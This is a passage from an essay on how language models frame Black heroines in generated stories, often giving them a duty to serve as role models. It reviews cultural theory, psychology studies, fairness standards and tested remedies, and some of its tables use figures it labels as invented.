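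Compliments could work the same way. European tourists praised Arab hospitality, for example. Settlers couldn't deny that hospitality, but they treated it as proof that Arabs had no idea how to save money.

Memmi's reasoning suggests a way to check generated stories. If a model gives a Black baker, a Black judge and a Black engineer the same inherited resilience, the trait probably comes from the racial label rather than anything else about the character. There is a hint of this in the comparison of generated personas with real people's self-descriptions, where "resilience" was still typical of Black personas even when the prompt gave an occupation.

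The parallel with colonial stereotypes is limited because Memmi explained those stereotypes by the interests they served. For example, the supposed weakness of colonised people justified a "protectorate". Applying his whole theory to Ruth requires saying who gains from her strength. One possible answer is that readers who believe Black women can endure anything will feel less need to help them, but this is another untested claim about readers.

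### Speaking for a whole community

Film-makers in 1980s Britain called the pressure to speak for one's race "the burden of representation". The art critic Kobena Mercer and the film-maker Isaac Julien explained the idea in a 1988 journal introduction, which Diagonal Thoughts' *The Handsworth Songs letters* reprints. Mercer later used the phrase in the title of *Black art and the burden of the representation* (1990).

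Julien and Mercer argue that when funders ration money and training, Black films appear one at a time, and audiences expect each one to speak for all Black people. Film-makers who may not get another chance try to say everything at once. The person on screen then becomes a mouthpiece, which encourages the stereotype that all Black people are the same. In the 1978 documentary *Word Is Out*, one woman asks the film-makers whether she will be the only Black lesbian in the film, because she doesn't want viewers to think that all Black lesbians are like her.

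A language model can write a thousand stories about Black women for little money, so no single story has to represent them all. Yet many of the stories that researchers have quoted read as if each were the only chance to say something about Black women. Individual users can still face a shortage of stories, though, because a pupil who asks a chatbot for one story sees only one heroine.

In *The matter of whiteness* (Dyer, 1997), the British film scholar Richard Dyer argues that Western culture presents white people as individual and "endlessly diverse", whereas other people "can only speak for their race". He gives an example from his own article on gay stereotypes, in which he had called a white film character a "fashion queen" and a Black one a "black queen". He also quotes Peggy McIntosh's list of white privileges, which includes never being asked to speak for everyone of her race.

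Dyer writes of white people's "illusion of their own infinite variety" and argues that stories about them have recurring positions and habits too. The Brazilian studies support him on this point, because so many of their white heroines follow the same plot of self-discovery. If Dyer is also right that only non-white people have to speak for their race, a model could give both groups equally narrow plots and still treat them unequally, because readers would generalise from Ruth and not from Helen.

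### Duties that people choose

Some artists have welcomed an obligation to their community. Young Black British artists in the early 1980s believed they were "under obligation" to make work that sided with Black people's struggle, as one of them recalls in *Black Art Now*. They fought racism through their art and wanted to belong to a distinctly Black culture. A critic who treated every such duty as a stereotype would have to condemn their work along with Ruth's story.

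Stories of solidarity can also be accurate. People open shops with a grandmother's recipes and mentor children from their own neighbourhood, and some readers look for fiction about that experience. The subject was still current when The Nation reprinted Hughes's essay for its 150th anniversary, in *Langston Hughes and Touré on Loving Blackness*. The magazine paired him with the writer Touré and said that Black artists still had to choose between carrying a message about the community and simply making art.

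The cultural theorist Stuart Hall wanted people to unite against racism without being treated as all alike. In a 1988 essay reprinted by Diagonal Thoughts, he credits the word "black" with uniting people of very different histories against racism in Britain. But he argues that replacing bad images with good ones is no longer enough, because it assumes that all Black people are good or that all are alike. Hall admired the film *My Beautiful Laundrette* because it refused to be always "positive". Its writer, Hanif Kureishi, called stories that are always positive "cheering fictions", in which the author works as a public relations officer.

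A generated story could meet Hall's standard and still frame its heroine collectively. Ruth could speak for the women who came before her while her aunt, who is one of them, tells the guests that the bakery is a waste of money. The community would then contain people who disagree, and Ruth would have to give something up to stay loyal to it.

Unlike Ruth, the British artists also chose their obligation and could give it up. *Black Art Now* says that its writer no longer has a new position to defend. A user who types "a Black woman" and "a bakery" hasn't chosen any obligation for the heroine. But if the user asks for a story about a Black woman who inspires local girls, the model is only following instructions.

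### The Ubuntu argument

McKenna and Tshuma, who collected stories about named South African characters, have a more basic objection to treating Helen as the normal case. They draw on Sabelo Mhlambi's work on Ubuntu, which understands personhood through relationships. In this account, AI systems that rely on Western texts and ethics instead treat a human being as an individual with plans, rights and an essentially private inner life. Measuring every character against that individual is already biased, so a test that scored Helen as neutral and Ruth as a deviation would be biased too.

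McKenna and Tshuma still object to the generated stories because they think the stories show an individualist's idea of communal life, not Ubuntu. Mthokozisi, the young man with the notebook of daunting goals, is dignified and sympathetic, but his difficult circumstances define him. They call the overall pattern racial paternalism, in which Black characters are defined by what they have to overcome and white characters by where they are going.

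The uneven distribution of communal themes supports their reading. Ubuntu is a claim about what makes anyone a person, so a model that wrote from that view would apply it to Afrikaner characters too. In ChatGPT's story about Schalk, the timetable lists a celebration with his family and a call to thank his teachers alongside registering early and checking on his application. These relationships don't seem to make him who he is.

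But the study's method leans towards individualism. To judge who had agency, McKenna and Tshuma asked which characters had plans, projects and places in institutions, and which had feelings, relationships and communal obligations. A critic who took Ubuntu seriously might think the first list, which describes Schalk, makes for a poorer life than the second. The study also doesn't compare the generated stories with stories by African authors. With that comparison, researchers could check whether relatives in human fiction argue with the main character, change and receive help in return, or mostly make sacrifices, as the generated relatives do.

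### What ten girls wrote

*What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a storytelling programme held in Pittsburgh over seven weekends in early 2025. Ten Black girls aged 10 to 12 made up characters and plots with AI tools, including ChatGPT, which they directed themselves.

The girls' characters included "an African rich girl wearing Jordan shoes", "a girl alien with boho braids" and a 14-year-old rock star and rebel who wants to "make the world normal again". Seven of the girls chose heroines about their own age. They filled their stories with things they knew, such as gyms, campsites, phones and Stanley water bottles.

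Race mattered to the participants. The girl who invented the rock star asked for a picture with "light skin", a common term in Black communities for a Black person with a lighter complexion, and got a white girl. She tried "a light chocolate skin", which came closer, but when she asked for a full-body picture, the heroine was white again. She got what she wanted only when she asked for "an African girl". Another participant asked for darker skin more than six times before she found words that worked.

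None of the published character descriptions mentions ancestral strength or a duty to inspire other Black girls. The rock star has the largest mission, which is to the world in general. These heroines are visibly Black, but they are also rich, rebellious or from another planet. The generated stories in the Brazilian studies seldom feature a Black heroine without giving her a duty to her race.

This evidence is thin, because Li and colleagues print only short descriptions of the stories. The organisers also influenced what the girls wrote by basing the programme on Afrofuturism, which imagines the future from Black perspectives, often through technology, and by asking what would happen if Black women and girls led the field. The question encouraged stories about heroines who lead, and the researchers describe the characters as heroes, leaders and innovators. Ten girls asked a different question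 might have written about other people, such as their grandmothers.

### How people react to positive stereotypes

Psychologists have tested some of the predictions that these arguments make about people, but mostly with direct statements about groups and not with stories.

In *When Compliments Fail to Flatter*, Siy and Cheryan report five studies of people who hear a positive stereotype about their own group. American-born Asian Americans who heard that Asians are good at maths thought less of the speaker and felt worse than those who heard no stereotype. Women responded similarly when told that women are nurturing. Participants' sense that the speaker had lumped them together with the rest of their group helped explain the reaction.

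People who thought of themselves mainly as independent individuals also reacted more negatively than those who thought of themselves mainly through their relationships. This gives the Ubuntu argument some experimental support, because it suggests that part of the injury comes from an individualist idea of the self. Two Black readers could react to Ruth in opposite ways without either misreading the story.

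In *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, Kay, Day and colleagues (2013) exposed people to the claim that Black Americans are superior athletes. The claim aroused less suspicion than negative stereotypes did, but it made people more likely to believe that differences between groups are biological and to apply negative stereotypes to Black people.

A heroine who inherits her strength from her ancestors might encourage the same belief in biological differences. This is uncertain, because the claim about athletes is about the bodies of a whole group, whereas Ruth's story is about one woman, who could have learned her strength from her family.

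### The cost of having to be strong

Research on the ideal of the "strong Black woman" is closer to the content of the stories. For *Superwoman Schema* (2010), Cheryl Woods-Giscombé held focus groups with 48 African American women. The women said they felt obliged to appear strong, hide their emotions and help others. They linked these obligations to stress and strained relationships, but also said that strength had helped them, their families and their communities survive.

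A later survey of 208 African American women, *Racial discrimination, the superwoman schema, and allostatic load* (Allen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), suggests that the parts of this ideal have different effects. Allostatic load measures the physical wear that builds up under long-term stress. Its link to racial discrimination was stronger among women who felt obliged to help others and weaker among those who felt obliged to appear strong.

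If the same were true of Ruth, her duty to the girls at the window would be a greater risk to her health than her great-grandmother's toughness. But the survey can't show that the sense of obligation caused the difference, and it didn't cover where the women had learned it. Fiction is one possible source, along with parents, churches and necessity. Some women in the focus groups also valued the ideal, so a story that respects it could seem realistic to them.

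### Do role models need a duty?

The evidence that role models can help people is better than the evidence that positive stories harm them. *The Long-Run Impacts of Same-Race Teachers* (Gershenson, Hart and colleagues, 2022) used a Tennessee experiment that had randomly assigned pupils to classes. Black pupils who had at least one Black teacher in their first four years of school were 9 percentage points more likely to finish high school than Black schoolmates who had none. The researchers suggest that the teachers may have been role models, although the teachers could also have taught or treated Black pupils differently.

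A test with a feature film is more relevant to fiction. For *Role Models in Movies*, Emma Riley randomly assigned secondary-school students in Uganda to watch *Queen of Katwe* or another film before their national exams. *Queen of Katwe* dramatises the life of Phiona Mutesi, a girl from a poor part of Kampala who became a chess champion. Younger students who saw it were less likely to fail, particularly in maths, and older students' total scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

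These findings are a good reason not to remove inspiring Black characters from generated fiction, but they don't show that such a character needs a duty to inspire. A heroine can be a role model for readers because she plays chess well and wants to win, even if nobody in the story expects her to set an example. Hurston's dentist might encourage a reader to study dentistry without giving a speech about it. Researchers could test this with two versions of the same success story, one with the watching girls and one without them.

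### Has anyone tested readers of generated stories?

None of the experiments above used machine-written fiction. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* argues that stereotyped classroom stories could damage students' sense of belonging, but its researchers didn't give the stories to students. They searched 150,000 short texts for the most egregious examples, not the most typical, and inferred the effects from earlier psychology research.

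One study they cite, from 1999, found that Asian American women did better on a maths test after a reminder of their Asian identity and worse after a reminder of their gender. Later attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success, and a reminder just before a test is very different from a short story. The researchers call for experiments on how generated text affects people, so their paper is better evidence of what models write than of how the stories affect readers.

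No published experiment appears to have compared readers of collectively and individually framed generated stories. A simple one could give each reader ten stories about Black women. Some would read about ten heroines like Ruth, and others about a mix of heroines, dentists, rebels and quitters. Afterwards, readers would estimate how much Black women differ from one another and predict how a Black woman they had never met would feel in an everyday situation. This would test both Hurston's fear that readers can't imagine ordinary inner lives and Dyer's claim that they generalise from Black characters. Repeating the experiment with matching stories about white women would show whether readers generalise less from characters like Helen.

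Until someone runs such a study, the claim that these stories change readers' beliefs remains a reasonable hypothesis. Even if no reader's beliefs change, people can object that models write white heroines with a freedom that Black heroines lack, but they need a standard for deciding when a difference between groups is unfair.

### Equal plots or realistic differences

One standard requires equal distributions. If two prompts differ only in race, every kind of plot should be equally common in the stories they produce:

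P(plot | Black heroine, prompt) = P(plot | white heroine, prompt)

The other standard allows differences that reflect the world. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) defend it in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, where they object to the assumption that a fair model always treats groups alike. Their example is the US military draft, which applies to men and not to women, so a model that gave the same answer for both would be wrong. They also separate questions of fact, such as who is subject to the draft, from questions of value, such as which insults do more damage to which group.

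The table applies both standards to stories about a woman who opens a bakery. All the figures are invented, including those for real bakers.

| | Stories: Black | Stories: white | Real bakers: Black | Real bakers: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank refuses her a loan | 30% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| She has to set an example for a group | 60% | 15% | 35% | 15% |
| She sells the shop without regret | 5% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

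Under the equal-distribution standard, the stories fail on all three rows. Under the difference-aware standard, the loan refusals are acceptable because they match what happens to real bakers, and removing them would hide discrimination. The gap in selling the shop fails because it has no basis in reality. The role-model duty falls in between, because 20 points of its 45-point gap reflect real experience and the other 25 are the model's exaggeration.

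Wang and colleagues score models with two measures:

Difference awareness = justified differences the model makes ÷ all justified differences

Context awareness = justified differences the model makes ÷ all differences the model makes

In the bakery example, two differences are justified and the model makes both, so its difference awareness is 100%. It makes three differences in total, of which two are justified, so its context awareness is 67%. A model that wrote identical plots for everyone would score zero on difference awareness. These scores suit the multiple-choice questions that Wang and colleagues used, but they are too coarse for fiction, because the model gets full credit for role-model duty even though its stories more than double the real gap.

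A standard of equal distributions is easier to check because it requires no survey of bakers. But a model could meet it by turning every Black heroine into Helen, which Hughes would have disliked, or by giving every white heroine a crowd of watching girls. Difference awareness avoids this forced sameness, but it requires facts about real lives, and facts about role-model duty are scarce. Nobody in the studies described here asked Black and white shopkeepers how often they feel that others of their race depend on them. A developer could also use a vague appeal to realism to excuse almost any stereotype.

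For a neutral prompt about a bakery, it therefore makes sense to start from equal rates and accept a difference only where there is evidence for it. Such evidence may well exist for loan refusals. For role-model duty, a difference might be partly justified if a survey found that Black shopkeepers feel that duty more often.

Even an accurate rate wouldn't settle how novelists should write their characters, because they have no obligation to match their heroines to a survey. If 35% of Black bakers feel that girls are watching them, the other 65% don't, and Hurston complained that readers never met people like that 65%.

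## Can the imbalance be corrected?

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce bias in generated stories, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether any of them makes role-model duty less common for Black characters. Bonil and colleagues came closest when they asked the models in their 82-story study to correct their own work.

### Asking a model to edit its own story

The researchers first asked the model whether there was "any bias in the text" and told it to comment on the bias. They then told it to rewrite the story without the bias. In chats without a Canvas editing window, they also asked the model to copy the biased passage before commenting on it.

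The examples they print come from GPT-4o with Canvas. In one story, Amina stands on her grandmother's porch in a fishing village and feels the breeze from the Atlantic. The model commented that the word "Atlantic" might make the story less relatable for readers who don't know that coast. In the passage about the tailor in Lagos, it objected that the contrast between city and village might imply that cities are superior. The passage then changed as follows:

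| Before | After |
|---|---|
| She heads for "the bustling city" | She heads for "the city" |
| She leaves the village's "dusty roads" | She leaves "her small village" |
| She works in Lagos | She works in "the city" |
| She stitches together "pieces of other people's dreams" | She is "crafting garments for others" |
| She wants to show the village girls that the world has room for their ambitions | No change |

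The model's comments on the new version again criticised the description of the village. The tailor was now less recognisably Nigerian but was still as much of a role model as before.

Bonil and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't identify the biases the researchers had found, and that the models' revisions mostly paraphrased or deleted details. The examples support this, but the test was harder than it looks, because neither request mentions race or role models and the asymmetry is a difference in rates across stories. A tailor who wants to encourage her cousins is a believable character, and a human editor who had read only her story couldn't know that white heroines seldom have such a duty.

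A fairer test would be to show the model a set of stories about Black and white women and ask how they differ. Another would be to name the duty and ask for a version without it, which is a simple editing task. Bonil and colleagues don't report how many stories the models revised or how often a revision removed the duty. Their test is good evidence that a vague request could fail in 2024, but it doesn't show whether a precise request would have worked, or how models released in 2026 would respond to either.

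Le Jeune and colleagues more recently tested whether models recognise stereotypes. They had 23 recent models and 247 people in Britain rate how harmful 1,580 pairings of characteristics from generated stories were. The average ratings of the two groups correlated moderately (0.62), but the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about education, employment and income, which were also among the most common harmful ones in their stories. The researchers therefore consider it a fragile remedy to have models judge their own output. The models also had an easier task than GPT-4o did, because the researchers had already spelled out each pairing.

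### Giving a model its own statistics

For *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) gave models information that a single story can't provide. Their method has three steps:

1. The model writes 24 stories about meeting 24 professionals in one field, such as law or food service, and gives each professional an ethnicity and gender. The researchers count how often each group appears.
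2. They show the model these counts and ask it to explain them, including which words in the prompt influenced the result.
3. They ask for 24 new stories with equal proportions of each group, and include the explanation in the prompt.

The researchers compared this method with the original prompt and with a direct request for balance. They generated 5,400 stories in total, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, across 25 occupational fields.

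The explanations varied in quality. Claude's explanation for food service mentioned a stereotype linking Asian cultures with culinary expertise. For personal care, GPT-4 Turbo replied that it had no access to the stories it was supposed to explain. Dimgba and colleagues treat the explanations as texts that may reveal useful patterns, not as evidence of human-like reasoning.

The results for gender were mixed. This table gives the share of the 25 fields in which a model wrote equal numbers of women and men:

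| Model | Original prompt | Direct request | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

For ethnicity, the target was 25% each for characters of African, European, Hispanic or Latino, and Asian or Pacific Islander descent. The researchers measured the distance from that target:

Distance = ½ × the sum of |actual share − 25%| over the four groups

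GPT-4 Turbo's distance from the target fell from 23.5% to 20.3%, so about one in five characters would still have to belong to a different group to reach it. Claude improved more. For combinations of ethnicity and gender, such as Hispanic women, its averages ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 times the target after the direct request, and from 0.7 to 1.3 times with the explanation.

The explanation may not account for all of that improvement. The final prompt also specified equal numbers of men and women "within each ethnicity", which the direct request did not. Testing a prompt with those words but no explanation would have separated the two effects.

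The method mainly changed which groups appeared, but Dimgba and colleagues also found some change in how characters were described. Claude's common words for Asian characters shifted from "patient" and "explained" to "optimized" and "led", which suggests more authority at work but doesn't show whether a character acts for herself or for a group.

The stories were also too short to show much about framing. Requests for 24 stories at once produced one to three sentences per story, while requests for a single story often produced more than 800 words. In Llama's printed samples, a Mexican baker called Juan makes croissants before the treatment, and a Mexican-American baker called Carlos makes empanadas after it. Claude's samples change in the opposite direction, from an Ethiopian-American woman who makes injera to a Hispanic bartender with a talent for cocktails. A model could meet every target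 in this study and still write every Black professional as a role model.

### Where other remedies act

Other remedies act on the prompt, the finished drafts or the model itself.

| Remedy | Acts on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the character's wishes and flaws | Prompt | Tested for gender, not race |
| Forbid stereotypes | Prompt | Tested for links between characteristics |
| Ask for several different plots | Prompt | A proposal for this problem |
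| Choose among many drafts | Finished drafts | A proposal for this problem |
| Train the model further | Model | Tested for genre, tone, style and names |

### Filling in the character

A writer can supply the details that a model would otherwise add:

> Write a short story about a Black woman who opens a bakery to annoy her sister. She is vain about her bread and hopeless with money.

The prompt gives this heroine a private motive. The persona study suggests that such details help only partly, because racially coded words remained distinctive even in full profiles.

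*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) is the closest test with stories. It used about 150,000 children's stories from five models. Prompts that named stereotypically male or female traits produced less gender bias than neutral prompts, but combining several male traits could increase the bias. Similarly, a writer who asks for a "resilient, nurturing" Black baker may get a more stereotyped character.

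Models don't always follow such instructions. *Fabula* (2026), a study of a storytelling tool developed with writers, quotes a writer who wanted a "sassy" older Central Asian woman like those she knew. The model kept making the character bland, which the writer attributed to a fear of offending.

Writing the prompt as an interview can also help. Lutz and colleagues found that in this format, Black personas mentioned resilience and strength less often, and non-white personas mentioned heritage and culture less often. In some versions, the persona had already stated their race in answer to a question. This is useful because the prompt still names the race, whereas a surname may reduce stereotypes only because the model doesn't associate it with a race. But the personas were describing themselves, and nobody seems to have tried the format for stories.

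General instructions have weaker effects. Le Jeune and colleagues tested two on 23 models with 3,555 prompts. Asking for "a focus on fairness and objectivity" had no measurable effect. Telling the models not to "propagate or rely on stereotypes" reduced the number of unusually common pairings from 393 to 327. Harmful pairings fell from 94 to 81, but not significantly after correcting for multiple tests. The researchers recorded characteristics such as job and religion, so their results can't show whether the instruction affected a character's duties.

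All of these remedies depend on what the user types, and a pupil who asks for "a short story about a Black woman" will probably add none of them. A developer could automatically add a motive picked at random from the same list for every heroine, whatever her race. This would make the starting motives equally common for Black and white heroines, although the model could still add girls who watch the heroine, even if she is a baker who only wants to annoy her sister.

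### Several plots and many drafts

A user could ask for five plot outlines with different motives and endings, then have the model write one in full. Outlines would avoid the problem in Dimgba and colleagues' study, where one reply had to contain 24 complete stories. The user would still have to check that the five outlines differed in more than their settings.

Choosing among finished drafts works only if the model sometimes writes the heroine without a role-model duty. If 60% of independent drafts include the duty, the chance that at least one of five doesn't is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If 95% do, the chance is only 23%. Someone also has to recognise the duty in each draft, and an automated selector could have the same racial biases as the annotators described earlier. Rejecting every draft with the duty would also prevent users from getting a story about a mentor when they wanted one.

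Raising the temperature, which makes less likely words more probable, is an unreliable substitute. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) cites research in which a higher temperature didn't necessarily increase variety and made the text less coherent.

### Training for variety

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos changed the models themselves, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They first trained the base versions on 18 million tokens of novels and stories. This weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, so they restored part of it by adding back some of the difference between the original chat and base versions:

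New model = retrained base + 0.6 × (original chat version − original base)

Next, the model wrote ten stories for each of 3,000 prompts. A second model labelled each story's genre, style and tone and listed its names. Stories earned more reward when the ten were spread evenly across the categories and repeated few names:

Name reward = (1 − average share of the other nine stories that contain the same name)⁵

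If the only name in a story is Amina and three of the other nine stories use it, the reward is (1 − 3/9)⁵, or about 0.13. If no other story uses the name, the reward is 1. A story received rewards for variety only if it met a minimum quality standard.

The training improved the qualities it rewarded. Ten Llama stories covered about two of nine genres before training and more than three afterwards. The distance between the stories' embeddings rose from 42% to 76% of the distance between human stories for the same prompts. For Gemma, it rose from 42% to 60%. Human raters gave sets of Llama stories 3.9 out of 5 for variety, compared with 2.8 and 3.0 for two earlier training methods, but they didn't rate stories from the original model.

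When the researchers rewarded distance between embeddings instead, that distance rose by about as much, but the score for variety of style fell below the original model's. Training can therefore make stories more different by an automated measure without varying the features that matter to a reader.

Training for variety can also damage the stories. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two earlier methods as increasing variety with little loss of quality. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos applied one of these methods to Llama with their own data, only 1.7% of the model's stories were complete.

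Returning to a base model isn't a clear solution either. Li and colleagues cite evidence that base models do better at tasks that require unpredictable writing. But *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which accounts for quality when measuring variety, found that further training increased variety in creative writing. A base model may produce more kinds of text, but many of them may be unusable.

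None of these training studies examined racial framing. A model trained to vary genre could still write a comedy, a thriller and a ghost story in which the Black heroine has to inspire the local girls. Developers could add a label for whom the heroine has to inspire, but they would need to avoid rewarding an even split between "duty" and "no duty", which would push both groups towards 50%. If the rates had been 60% for Black heroines and 15% for white ones, most of the change would come from giving more white heroines a duty.

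### Two ways to close the gap badly

A remedy can close the racial gap by leaving race out of the story. GPT-4o's revision did this to a small extent when it deleted the mention of Lagos but kept the duty. A writer quoted in *Fabula* asked for a Muslim character and got "a generic Muslim name", with nothing else added to the story. If a model treated every request for a Black woman as a request for "a woman", it might write Black and white heroines identically, but the user wouldn't get the character they asked for.

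A remedy can also give every character the same personal story. For example, a Black baker might keep her braids and her grandmother's recipes but now, like everyone else, sell up, move to the coast and learn to paint. She would no longer represent her race, but her story would still follow a stock plot. Rettberg and Wigers have shown that one model can repeat a plot across more than 200 nationalities while changing the local details.

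### Three measures of success

Measuring a remedy three ways, before and after, would expose both failures:

- **The gap in role-model duty.** This is the rate for Black heroines minus the rate for white heroines, estimated from matched prompts as described earlier.
- **The variety of plots within each group.** This is the chance that two randomly chosen stories about the same group have different kinds of plot.
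- **The presence of identity.** This is the share of stories about Black women in which her racial or cultural identity is evident.

Suppose that coders sort the stories into four kinds of plot: serving a community, finding oneself, love and crime. Before any remedy, these make up 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the stories about Black women, so their variety is:

Variety = 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.58

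For white women, the shares are 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%, which also gives 0.58. The table compares three invented remedies.

| | Before | Race removed | Same quest for all | Varied plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-model duty, Black heroines | 60% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| Role-model duty, white heroines | 15% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Gap in percentage points | 45 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Variety, Black heroines | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
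| Variety, white heroines | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Identity present, Black heroines | 95% | 5% | 95% | 90% |

Two of the remedies reduce the gap to zero but fail in other ways. One lowers identity from 95% to 5%, and the other lowers variety from 0.58 to 0.27. A developer who measured only the gap would miss these losses and choose one of the two. The last remedy leaves a gap of 5 points, and whether that is acceptable depends on the developer's standard of fairness.

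Each measure has a loophole. A model could close the gap by giving white heroines a crowd of watching girls too, so researchers should publish the rate for each group as well as the gap. The variety measure depends on how coders define the plots, and a model could satisfy the identity measure with a single mention of skin colour. Coders should therefore record whether identity appears only as a name or label, or also in what the heroine does, says or notices. They need the unmasked text to do this, so different coders should judge role-model duty without knowing her race.
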